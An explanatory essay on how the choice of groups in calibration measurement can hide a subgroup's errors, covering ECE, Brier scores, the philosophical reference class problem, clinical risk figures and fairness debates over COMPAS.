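# How the choice of groups in AI calibration decides whose errors are hidden

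## How calibration is measured, and how a group's errors disappear in an average

A system is well calibrated on a group of cases if the probabilities it states match how often the outcomes occur. For example, when a well-calibrated weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. The same test applies to any AI system that attaches probabilities to its predictions, such as hospital software that gives a patient a 12% chance of a heart attack, or a chatbot that says it is 90% sure of an answer.

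For systems that answer questions, confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer being correct. A system is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of answers it gets right, and underconfident when it is lower. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish three kinds of confidence in large language models, the systems behind chatbots: the probability the model computes for the words of its answer, the figure it gives when a user asks how sure it is, and the confidence readers infer from hedging or refusals. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not. They also reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

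A calibration figure describes how a system performs on a particular group of cases, and every case belongs to many groups. A question about how two drugs interact is a medical question, a short question, a question in English and a question answered at 90% confidence. The system's confidence levels may be accurate for one of those groups and badly wrong for another.

### Why one prediction cannot be checked alone

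A forecast of a 70% chance of rain may still be good if the day stays dry, because it allows for dry days. A single outcome can contradict a forecast only if the stated probability was 0% or 100%. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, therefore judges forecasts by what happened across many cases. He doesn't compare a forecast with the event's "true probability" or assume that one exists.

*On the Richness of Calibration* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2023) starts from an ideal in which the evaluator has a huge number of records with exactly the same inputs, such as the same question or patients identical in every recorded respect. The evaluator could then compare the prediction for that input with how often the outcome occurred. Real datasets hold few such duplicates and often none, so the evaluator has to include cases that differ from the one of interest, and someone has to decide which differences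 to ignore.

Once there is a group, its signed error is the average prediction minus the observed frequency:

$$c(I) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}(p_i - y_i)$$

Here I is the group, |I| is the number of cases in it, p_i is the probability stated for case i, and y_i is 1 if the outcome occurred (for a question, if the answer was right) and 0 if it did not. A positive error on a set of answers means overconfidence, and a negative error means underconfidence. The formula can be applied to a single answer, but the result doesn't show whether the stated probability was sensible. An answer given with 90% confidence has an error of −10 percentage points if it is right and +90 if it is wrong.

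### Reliability diagrams, expected calibration error and the Brier score

Evaluators usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width, and sort the predictions into them. For each bin, they plot the observed frequency against the average prediction. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. For a system that answers questions, a point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence.

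Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It takes each bin's signed error, drops the sign, and averages over the bins, weighting each by its share of the N cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,|c(B_k)|$$

The choice of bins can greatly change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose an algorithm that picks the bins automatically, assuming that higher forecasts go with higher observed frequencies. Wide bins can also let errors cancel out, as in this example adapted from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026). A forecaster announces a 25% chance of rain on half of the days and 75% on the other half, but it rains half the time whichever forecast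 was given. Every forecast is off by 25 percentage points, yet with all the days in one bin the ECE is zero, because the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 50%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believed. His original version adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no outcomes runs from 0 to 1. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19. The base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in a group, was therefore 30%, and a forecaster who announced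 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The same forecast of 30% every time would have had a perfect ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a system can bring its ECE toward zero just by stating its overall accuracy on every question.

### Ten thousand questions at 90%

Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions and states 90% confidence for each. Of these, 9,800 are everyday questions, and it gets 91% of them right. The other 200 concern rare drug interactions, and it gets 41% of those right.

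| Group | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 9,800 | 8,918 | 91% | −1 point |
| Rare drug interactions | 200 | 82 | 41% | +49 points |
| All questions | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 0 |

The assistant gives every answer 90% confidence, and 90% of all its answers are correct, so the reliability diagram has a single point, which lies on the diagonal. The ECE is zero with any number of bins. A pharmacist who asked only about rare interactions would still get a wrong answer about six times in ten, each time at 90% confidence.

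The 49-point error disappears from the average because the two errors have opposite signs and the rare group is small. If a group makes up a share μ of all cases and has a signed error e, an error of −μe/(1 − μ) on the remaining cases cancels it exactly. With μ = 0.02 and e = 0.49, that is one point of underconfidence on everyday questions, which few evaluators would worry about. The example uses a uniform 90% confidence to keep the arithmetic simple, but the same cancellation can happen inside each bin of a system whose confidence varies.

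The problem does worsen the assistant's Brier score, which is 0.0900. Had the assistant stated 91% for everyday questions and 41% for the drug questions, it would have scored 0.0851. The difference, 0.0049, is an example of what *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls grouping loss, the loss that remains after calibration by stated value because cases with the same stated value have different true probabilities. An evaluator who sees only 0.0900 cannot tell whether the questions were hard or a group's errors were hidden. Grouping loss is not always small. For the image classifier ConvNeXt, *Beyond calibration* reports that it is larger than calibration loss.

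The same pattern appears in real data. *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kelly and Smyth, 2022) describes a model that predicts cardiovascular disease, built and tested on 70,000 patient records. After Platt scaling, a standard correction that maps each stated probability to a new one, the model's ECE was only 0.74%. But the adjusted predictions were underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and significantly overconfident for older ones.

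They also proved how far the two measures can differ. For a yes-or-no prediction, the ECE can be zero while the average error across the values of some other variable, such as age, is 25 points. The opposite can happen too. But when a system errs in the same direction everywhere, the two measures must be equal because no errors cancel. Their model of census incomes was initially overconfident at every age, so its error was 20.67% on both measures. A correction based on stated probabilities cut the ECE to 1.65%, but the error by age only fell to 9.59%. The correction had made the model underconfident for people younger than 35 or older than 65 while leaving it overconfident for those in between, and these errors offset each other in the ECE.

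### Grouping by stated probability or by input

Höltgen and Williamson break any calibration score into four choices: the principle for grouping cases, the size of the groups, their structure, and the rule that combines the group errors into one number. The usual principle is to group cases by stated probability. In the example, that puts all 10,000 questions together and gives an error of zero. Grouping by input, here the question's topic, gives errors of −1 and +49.

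They tentatively suggest that the habit of grouping by stated probability has partly historical roots. Until well into the 1970s, most research on evaluating probability forecasts appeared in meteorology journals. Human forecasters made the predictions, and evaluators saw only the forecasts and outcomes, not the information behind them, so they could group only by forecast. The forecasters also kept to round values such as multiples of 10%, so evaluators could group days with the same forecast without having to choose bins. Some forecasters apparently sorted occasions into ordered categories of likelihood and then assigned a number to each category, which made evaluation by category seem even more natural. When statisticians took up the subject, they kept weather forecasting as their main example.

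Dawid, who belongs to that tradition, saw that such a check is easy to pass. Suppose it rains only on odd-numbered days, which are half of all days, and a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day. The forecaster passes when all days are checked together, but fails when only the odd-numbered days are checked, because it rains on all of them. Dawid's strictest standard requires calibration on every subset of days that someone could pick out using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two rainy days.

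Grouping by stated probability quickly exposes general overconfidence, and people can agree on how far 0.8 is from 0.9. It is harder to agree on how similar two medical questions are, and Höltgen and Williamson quote the philosopher Nelson Goodman's verdict that similarity is "as undependable as indispensable". Grouping by input alone can also hide errors. Suppose the assistant stated 82% for half of the drug questions and 0% for the other half, and got 41% right in each half. Its average confidence would match its accuracy, so the topic's measured error would be zero even though every stated probability was 41 points off. Multicalibration, which means approximate calibration inside every group of a chosen, possibly overlapping, collection, is one response to this problem.

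### How large a group to take

Suppose 800 of the everyday questions are also medical, and the assistant gets 91% of these right as well. An evaluator who checks all 1,000 medical questions together finds 810 right answers and an overconfidence of 9 points. That result might justify general caution about medical answers, but it doesn't show that the assistant is wrong more often than right on one kind of medical question.

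Höltgen and Williamson prove that if two separate groups each have an error of at most some amount, then so does their union. The converse does not hold, because a system can be perfectly calibrated on the union and on neither part. Finer groups therefore reveal more errors, but the measurements are less stable, because the variance of a measured error is inversely proportional to the number of cases. For 200 drug questions the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain a gap of 49. For 10 such questions it would be nearly 16 points. With one question per group, the measure cannot distinguish good calibration from bad. The average absolute error is 18 points for this assistant, and it would be about 18 points for an assistant that said 90% every time and had exactly a 90% chance of being right on each question.

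### Separate groups or overlapping ones

An evaluator can divide the cases into bins or topics, so that each case belongs to exactly one group, or let groups overlap. One overlapping scheme gives each case its own group of k nearest neighbours, the k cases most similar to it. Another uses a kernel, which counts all cases in each group but gives less weight to those less similar to the case at its centre.

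If the questions most similar to a drug question are the other drug questions, its group error is 49 points with a neighbourhood of 200. With 400, half of the neighbourhood consists of everyday questions and the error drops to 24 points. With 1,000, it drops to 9. A case can no longer fall on the wrong side of a hard border between groups, but someone still has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, k.

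Höltgen and Williamson show that such local errors converge on the true error at each point as the dataset grows without limit, provided that k also grows while its share of the dataset shrinks toward zero. Their proof assumes that a true probability distribution exists, which they regard as questionable. Neighbourhoods can also overlap unevenly, so that one case belongs to a great many of them and another only to its own.

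All of this depends on a good measure of similarity. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, learn one from the errors. They train a neural network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, and a kernel then averages the errors of neighbours. They first tested this on artificial data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated, for which the ordinary reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The method was not given the cluster labels, but its estimate of the local error had a correlation of 0.95 with the true error. They then ran it on 12 language models and four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 pairings, the calibration error of the worst region exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06, and those regions held 41% of the test cases on average. Hidden errors can therefore affect a much larger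 share of cases than the drug questions in the example. However, the training penalises neighbourhoods with too few cases, to keep the network from fitting noise, so the method may well overlook a group with a 2% share.

### Combining the errors

Even an evaluator who has found the right groups can lose the result again at the last step. These are the scores that different rules give for the same assistant, in percentage points:

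| Rule for combining absolute errors | Grouped by stated confidence | Grouped by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by group size, as in ECE | 0 | 1.96 |
| Average over the worst-off tenth of questions | 0 | 10.6 |
| Average with each group counted equally | 0 | 25 |
| Largest group error | 0 | 49 |

The evaluator who grouped by stated confidence has only one error to combine, and it is zero, so no rule for combining errors can reveal the miscalibration. When the errors are measured by topic, 49 points of overconfidence about drug interactions and one point of underconfidence about everything else each contribute 0.98 points to the size-weighted average. For this reason, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the ECE of the worst subgroup alongside its share-weighted errors.

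Höltgen and Williamson propose five conditions for a sensible rule for combining group errors into one score. One condition is that larger group errors should never lower the score. They show that the rules that meet all five give scores between the average and the maximum of the group errors. One such rule averages the errors over the worst-off tenth, a measure known in financial risk as conditional value at risk. The evaluator chooses the fraction, and a smaller fraction gives the worst groups more weight.

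The rule makes a large difference in practice. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, reports an average ECE of about 0.07 across 1,248 group-level results. The error in the worst bin averaged 0.341, roughly five times as large. Switching from bins of equal width to bins with equal numbers of patients changed the ECE by only about 0.01. Some of the gap between the average and the worst bin is probably noise, because taking the maximum favors bins whose measured error is high by chance, and these measurements vary most in bins with few patients.

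Dropping the sign loses information too. Errors of +10 and −10 have the same absolute value, but if the prediction is a borrower's risk of default, lenders will turn away one group too often and lend to the other too readily. For questions of fairness, Höltgen and Williamson therefore keep the signs and measure the spread of the groups' errors. In the example with two topics, the errors have a range of 50 points. The standard deviation, which they also list as a measure of spread, is only 7 points if each topic is weighted by its number of questions.

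## The reference class problem in philosophy

Anyone who makes a prediction has to choose a group, just as the evaluator who checks it does. To estimate the chance that a particular man will die within the year, an insurer has to use the death rate of some group he belongs to. Philosophers call a group used this way a reference class. Because the man belongs to many groups with different death rates, the insurer could justify many different probabilities for him. This is the reference class problem, which the English logician John Venn was writing about in 1866.

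### Venn on nested and overlapping classes

Venn imagines having to find the right statistics for a man named John Smith. Smith is a man and an animal, and he may also come from a cold country and have tuberculosis. Venn holds that nothing about Smith himself makes one of these classes the proper one, so the choice has to rest on outside considerations.

Belonging to several classes does no harm in ordinary logic, because true statements about all the members of each class never lead to conflicting conclusions about Smith. Frequencies can support conflicting conclusions. Venn supposes that 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. All these figures can be true, and a 30-year-old man with cancer who lives in India belongs to all three classes.

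Venn considered the difficulty mild when one class lies inside another. He supposed that 99 in 100 animals die within a year, but nobody would use that figure to estimate Smith's chances of survival, because most animals are too unlike him. A narrower class is better as long as it has enough members to give a stable average. Each attribute the insurer ignores adds cases but makes them less like Smith, and Venn advised stopping when the gain in numbers no longer outweighs the loss in resemblance. Insurance offices of his day did roughly this when they sorted trades into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous.

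Venn thought the problem much worse when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. A doctor can't tell from these two statistics whether to send an Englishman with tuberculosis there. If each statistic came from 1,000 people, and 50 people belonged to both groups, Madeira could have harmed all 50 or benefited all 50 without changing either figure. Venn admitted that in practice a doctor would go by the tuberculosis, since the state of a man's lungs probably matters more to his health than his birthplace. But the doctor would be relying on medical knowledge that the two statistics don't contain.

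### Reichenbach's rule and Salmon's

The best-known advice on choosing a reference class is still that of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1949 recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, explains why the advice requires both narrowness and reliable statistics. Narrower classes tend to give more accurate predictions, but the narrowest class of all contains only the case in question.

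A US court once used a reference class to estimate how much heroin a smuggler had carried. Customs officers caught Charles Shonubi at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin, and evidence at his trial showed that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total amount, so the court multiplied 427.7 by eight. An appeals court threw out this estimate because it lacked "specific evidence". The next estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Critics asked why the class should not be all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors, since he worked as one on the George Washington Bridge.

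When the narrowest class is empty or tiny, Reichenbach's rule therefore selects a wider one. How much wider depends on what "reliable" means, and he did not define it. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, objects that the word is vague and that a large sample alone does not settle its meaning. Buchholz replies that, for someone who wants to predict, information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions. That test is reasonable, but measuring accuracy still requires choosing a group of cases.

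The rule gives no answer for overlapping classes. Buchholz gives the example of men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair. Both classes are narrower than men in general, but neither lies inside the other. Counting attributes doesn't help, because each class adds exactly one.

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, proposed a different test in 1971. He asked which attributes make a difference to the outcome. Within a class A, an attribute C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

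$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

that is, if members of A with attribute C have the outcome more or less often than members of A in general. Salmon's advice was to divide the starting class by every relevant attribute and by no irrelevant one. The result is a homogeneous class, in which no further division changes the frequency, and he recommended the broadest such class. This disposes of some overlaps. If hair colour makes no difference to mortality and weight does, the right class for a heavy man with dark hair is heavy men of any hair colour, which also provides more cases.

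If both attributes matter, though, Salmon's rule calls for the people who have both, and there may be no data on them. Without that data, nobody can check whether the wider classes were homogeneous to begin with. For example, nobody can tell whether being English makes a difference among tuberculosis patients in Madeira without figures for the English patients there. Salmon allowed for ignorance by distinguishing a class that no *known* relevant attribute divides further from a class that no relevant attribute, known or unknown, divides further. Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that the stricter standard covers every possible way of dividing the data, so nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data.

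A related difficulty with the weaker standard is that almost any division of real records changes the observed frequency a little. If the division continues until each class has one member, every frequency is 0 or 1. Someone has to decide which differences are due to chance, and that takes a reasonable number of cases in each class, a requirement Reichenbach left vague.

### Alfred at the rodeo

*The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (Bolinger, 2020) describes a case that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented in 1977. An event sells only 25 admissions, but 500 people are in the stands. Those who paid used cash and got no tickets, so there is no further evidence about anyone in the crowd. Alfred is in the crowd, and the chance that he did not pay is 0.95. A civil court normally needs only to find a claim more likely true than false, yet it seems wrong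 to hold Alfred liable on this evidence.

Here everyone at least agrees on the 0.95. In another version by Bolinger, which Roth and Tolbert quote, Alfred is a Canadian and a former boy scout, and the evidence about him no longer gives one number:

| Class | Members | Paid | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Former boy scouts | 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
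| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Canadian former boy scouts | 1 (Alfred) | unknown | unknown |

Under Reichenbach's rule, the answer depends on how many cases make a statistic reliable. If it takes a large number, we have to use the whole crowd and conclude that Alfred almost certainly sneaked in. If ten cases are enough, we can use the former boy scouts and conclude that he very probably paid. If three are also enough, the rule cannot decide whether the probability that he sneaked in is 0.10 or 0.33. Under Salmon's rule, both attributes look relevant, so the right class is Canadian former boy scouts. Alfred is the only member of that class, so it contains no other cases from which to estimate whether he paid.

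Taken literally, these head counts imply that Alfred paid. Nine boy scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid in all. At least one person who paid must therefore be both a boy scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only candidate. This seems to be an accident of the numbers. If eleven people had paid, the share of non-payers would still round to 0.99, but Alfred might or might not have paid.

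Combining the figures instead of choosing among them gives a result that depends mostly on how being Canadian is assumed to relate to having been a scout. If the two are unrelated, both among people who paid and among people who did not, then with eleven payers the chance that Alfred did not pay is about 1 in 1,600, far below any figure in the table. The data do not support this independence assumption, and if Canadian scouts had a tradition of climbing the fence, the chance could be close to 1.

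### The Cosmos Club

The historian John Hope Franklin described a real case in his memoirs. The night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, D.C. A white woman saw him walking through the club, held out her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were black. He told her that all of the attendants were in uniform, and that if she gave the check to one of them, perhaps she could get her coat.

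Frequencies strongly supported the woman's guess. Suppose 60 black men were in the club that evening and 59 of them were attendants. If she had given each a 98% chance of being an attendant, her predictions would have been almost perfectly calibrated over the 60. All of the error would have fallen on Franklin, the only member among them, and on an evening with more black members it would have fallen on them too. White guests would have faced no such risk. The signed error for black members is 98 points, and it disappears from the average just as the assistant's error on rare drug interactions did.

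In Franklin's case, unlike Alfred's, the woman had the data she needed. All the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so she could have placed him in the class of men without uniforms and known he wasn't an attendant. Instead, she relied on his race and ignored his lack of a uniform.

Bolinger argues that the woman would still be making a mistake however strong the statistics were. The argument depends on the difference between having a high degree of belief in a claim and accepting it. A person who accepts that Franklin is an attendant stops considering the possibility that he isn't and acts accordingly. When the evidence only makes the claim probable, accepting it is rational only if the remaining chance of error is too small to affect what the person should do, given how bad a mistake would be.

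Many people make the same inference from the same visible trait, so the same people risk being misjudged throughout their lives, even if one such mistake may seem a minor embarrassment. Bolinger mentions black professors mistaken for custodians and a president mistaken for a valet. Repeated often enough, such mistakes limit people's opportunities to be recognised as having authority and to advance. The woman's guess adds to that pattern, which makes being wrong more serious, while waiting for a man in uniform would be little trouble. The same reasoning permits the guess when little depends on it. If the woman were across the room and knew that she would see a nameplate, or none, before she spoke, she could walk over assuming that Franklin was staff.

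This account explains why a good frequency may not be enough to act on, but not which frequency to believe. Bolinger adds a separate condition for that. People may match their degree of belief to the frequency in a class only if they have a justification for treating that class as the relevant one. For a tumour, the justification could be that size and shape reflect the causes of cancer. Some philosophers set a higher standard for predictions about people, who may choose to act differently from others in their class. Bolinger takes a moderate position, holding that demographic statistics will often fail the test but can pass it when social or natural causes really do converge on the members of a group.

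### Hájek's two problems

The cases so far raise two questions. What is the probability that Alfred did not pay? And which probability should a judge use? Hájek calls the first kind metaphysical and the second epistemological, and he thinks only the first has a clear answer.

Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities, such as P(A), and define conditional ones from them:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

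Hájek reverses the order and treats the conditional probability as basic. On this view, "the probability that Alfred did not pay" is an incomplete expression, like "the distance to Paris" without a starting point. The probability is 0.99 given that he was at the rodeo and 0.10 given that he was there and had been a boy scout. These are answers to different questions, so they do not contradict each other. The metaphysical problem disappears because there is no further fact about which of them is Alfred's real probability.

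The judge still has to rule, and an insurer has to charge John Smith one premium. Knowing that every probability is relative to a class doesn't tell them which class to use, so the epistemological problem remains. Travellers measuring a distance know where they are starting from, but Alfred's judge has several correct classes to start from and no rule for choosing among them.

Many philosophers had treated the reference class problem as a defect of theories that define probability as frequency, but Hájek argues that the rival theories share it. As Bolinger summarises his case, a theory that defines probability as a physical tendency also needs a reference class before it yields a number. A theory of logical support needs a choice of evidence, and the classical theory, which counts equally possible cases, needs a way to divide up the possibilities.

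Some versions of the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief avoid the reference class problem, but only by allowing beliefs that the evidence doesn't support. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow and 1% sure that it won't. These beliefs are coherent, so the most permissive theory allows them. Any theory that rules them out because of the evidence has to specify which evidence counts, and then it faces the problem again. Others draw more radical conclusions. Hu uses the problem to argue against calibration, and Höltgen holds that it is not a real problem.

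### Whether neural networks overcome the problem

Buchholz makes the boldest claim for machine learning, arguing that deep neural networks can sometimes find a reference class that is narrow, reliable and homogeneous all at once. His claim covers predictions of a label or a quantity, such as what a photograph shows or how much heroin a smuggler carried, and he does not apply it to probabilities.

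He starts from the idea, which the legal scholar Edward Cheng applied to the Shonubi case, that choosing a reference class amounts to choosing which variables to put in a statistical model. Classical methods work poorly when each case has more recorded attributes than there are cases. A model that uses all of the attributes can fit its data exactly but predict new cases badly, which statisticians call overfitting. Keeping only a few attributes avoids this but may discard many relevant ones.

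Large neural networks often avoid the dilemma. As researchers make a model bigger, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the classical theory predicts. But Belkin and colleagues found in 2019 that the error can fall again once the model is big enough to fit every training example exactly, typically to below its earlier minimum. One explanation is that the usual training procedure tends to produce small weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts. Drawing on both points, Buchholz reasons that the network must use every relevant attribute because training minimises error, and must give little or no weight to irrelevant ones because the weights stay small. A network that classifies photographs therefore starts from a very narrow class, with each pixel as an attribute, and ends with a homogeneous one.

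He states several limits. Training may stop short of the lowest possible error, and tiny changes to an image can fool some networks. The argument also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data.

Even within those limits, a preference for small weights does not seem to ensure that a model relies on relevant attributes. Suppose an outcome depends only on a first attribute, and a second attribute happens to have the same value as the first in every training case. A simple linear model can fit the data by giving the first attribute a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. Weights of ½ and ½ fit equally well and are smaller overall, because their squares add up to ½ instead of 1. A preference for small weights therefore favours the solution that uses the irrelevant attribute. That solution predicts perfectly when the two attributes match, but its predictions are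 wrong for any group in which they differ.

Accuracy on new cases is also an average. In the earlier example, the assistant got 59% of the rare drug questions wrong, but these mistakes made up only 1.2 points of its 10% overall error rate. So a network could pass Buchholz's test comfortably even if it used a badly chosen class for rare cases.

Buchholz's restriction to labels and quantities also matters. The pixels of a photograph nearly always determine what it shows, but two patients with identical records can differ in whether they have a heart attack. A network that fitted every past outcome exactly would give each past patient a risk of 0% or 100%, in effect putting each patient in a class of one. Roth and Tolbert, who propose their own resolution for people who make many predictions at once, see training a model as an automatic search for groupings that does not avoid the reference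 class problem. That seems right for probabilities. Buchholz has good grounds for the more modest claim that networks can use far more attributes than classical methods could.

### What a 3% risk means for one patient

Doctors face this problem every day. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, discusses a chart that the Mayo Clinic made to help patients decide whether to take statins, which lower cholesterol. In one low-risk population, 3 in 100 people will have a heart attack within ten years without the drug and 2 in 100 with it. Doctors tend to tell such a patient that a statin will lower "your risk" from 3% to 2%, as if the risk were a physical property of the patient's body.

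Fuller doubts that the studies support this way of talking. Heart attacks result from biological mechanisms, and it isn't obvious that these involve any chance. If they don't, each patient's real risk is either 0% or 100%, and no patient has a 3% risk. Even if individual risks lie in between, an average over a mixed population may be far from most of them. The rate of heart attack or stroke ranges from below 1% to above 50% across common subgroups of patients. Fuller compares the patient to a ball from an urn. Someone who says a ball has a 3% chance of being grey has learned this from the other balls in the urn, without examining that ball.

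He therefore proposes to read the 3% as a rational credence, the degree of belief a doctor should have if the study is the only evidence. It then measures the doctor's uncertainty, which includes not knowing where this patient falls in the mixed population. This credence can be reasonable even if the patient's outcome is already determined.

The same caution applies to the drug's benefit. The chart shows the statin saving one person in 100 from a heart attack, but the trials measured only the net effect. The net effect would be the same if the drug had prevented heart attacks in three people and caused them in two.

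Devanesan replies that Fuller has changed the meaning of the number without saying how to choose it. He agrees that 3% is the rational credence if the study is all the doctor knows, but doctors almost always know more. The patient may have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and each of these facts puts her in a class with a different rate. Her doctor needs one credence that accounts for all of them, but usually no study covers people who match her in every respect. Fuller hopes that clinical judgment can help, and Devanesan answers that this is no solution until someone explains how evidence constrains the judgment.

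Devanesan is right on this point, and Fuller comes close to agreeing. At the end of his article, Fuller concedes that the credence still reflects a fact about the population, not facts particular to the person, and that this part of the problem is unresolved. His proposal is still a useful warning against treating a group's frequency as a measurement of each member, but it doesn't help a doctor choose the group.

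Devanesan suggests building causal models, which represent how the factors produce the outcome, and deriving the individual probability from them. In his example, a patient takes two drugs that researchers have studied only separately. Suppose that each drug alone lowers the risk of a heart attack from 3% to 2%. If each removes one percentage point regardless of the other, the patient's risk is 1%. If each removes a third of the remaining risk, it is about 1.3%. If the drugs cancel out, it is still 3%, and side effects could make it higher. Devanesan concludes that a doctor without evidence about the interaction cannot rationally adopt any credence.

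This goes a little too far, because the patient needs an answer, and refusing to form a view about the drugs also has consequences. A pharmacologist who knows how the two drugs act may have good reason to prefer one of these models. But the results of testing each drug alone would fit all of the models, so the choice would rest on the pharmacologist's theory until someone studied people who take both.

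## What calibration within groups tells us about one person

Judges, like doctors, have to decide about one person at a time, and in many American courts they consult a risk score to do so. COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its questionnaire covers matters such as prior arrests and employment, but not race.

In 2016, journalists compared the risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their new arrests in the two years after scoring. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Northpointe and other critics replied that the scores predicted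 equally well for both races.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these findings are compatible. At each score, black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate. But 51% of black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants, and this difference in base rates makes the error rates differ too. Suppose that in both groups the tool labels 60% of future reoffenders as higher risk, and that 60% of the people with that label reoffend. Of 100 black defendants, 51 reoffend and about 31 of these get the label. About 20 people who don't reoffend must then also get it, which is 42% of the 49 who don't reoffend. The same arithmetic gives 26% for white defendants.

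These base rates are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing mistake had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the two error rates that started the dispute.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They compare average scores instead of labels: people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. Let b be a group's base rate, s₁ the average score of its members who reoffend and s₀ the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

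$$b\,s_1 + (1-b)\,s_0 = b, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{s_0}{1-s_1} = \frac{b}{1-b}$$

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction and leaves the first fraction undefined. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a tool that nearly satisfies all of them needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes Spanning, a weaker condition related to calibration, which avoids the conflict in some less trivial cases.

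### Why calibration became the favourite

Anyone who wanted a fairness criterion now had to choose, and many chose calibration within groups. Kleinberg and colleagues don't say how to resolve the conflict, but they call calibration crucial. If people with the same score reoffended at different rates depending on their group, a judge would have an incentive to treat them differently. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes decisions that rely on a score miscalibrated in this way as systematically less justified for one group than for the other.

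ProPublica defended equal error rates in its reply to Northpointe, arguing that a tool that looks unbiased to judges looks very different to defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals. Loi and Heitz (2022) respond in *Is calibration a fairness requirement* that ProPublica's original story gives no clear argument for treating unequal error rates as discrimination.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label, gives that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. Half the coins in each room land heads, as expected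 from their labels.

The algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the people in room A whose coins land tails, and for 40% of those in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for 10% of the people in room A whose coins land heads, and for 40% of those in room B. Yet nobody can complain of unfair treatment because of their room, since the algorithm ignores rooms and makes the best possible use of the labels. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. He concludes that the other ten are not necessary for fairness, though violating them may still be evidence that something is wrong.

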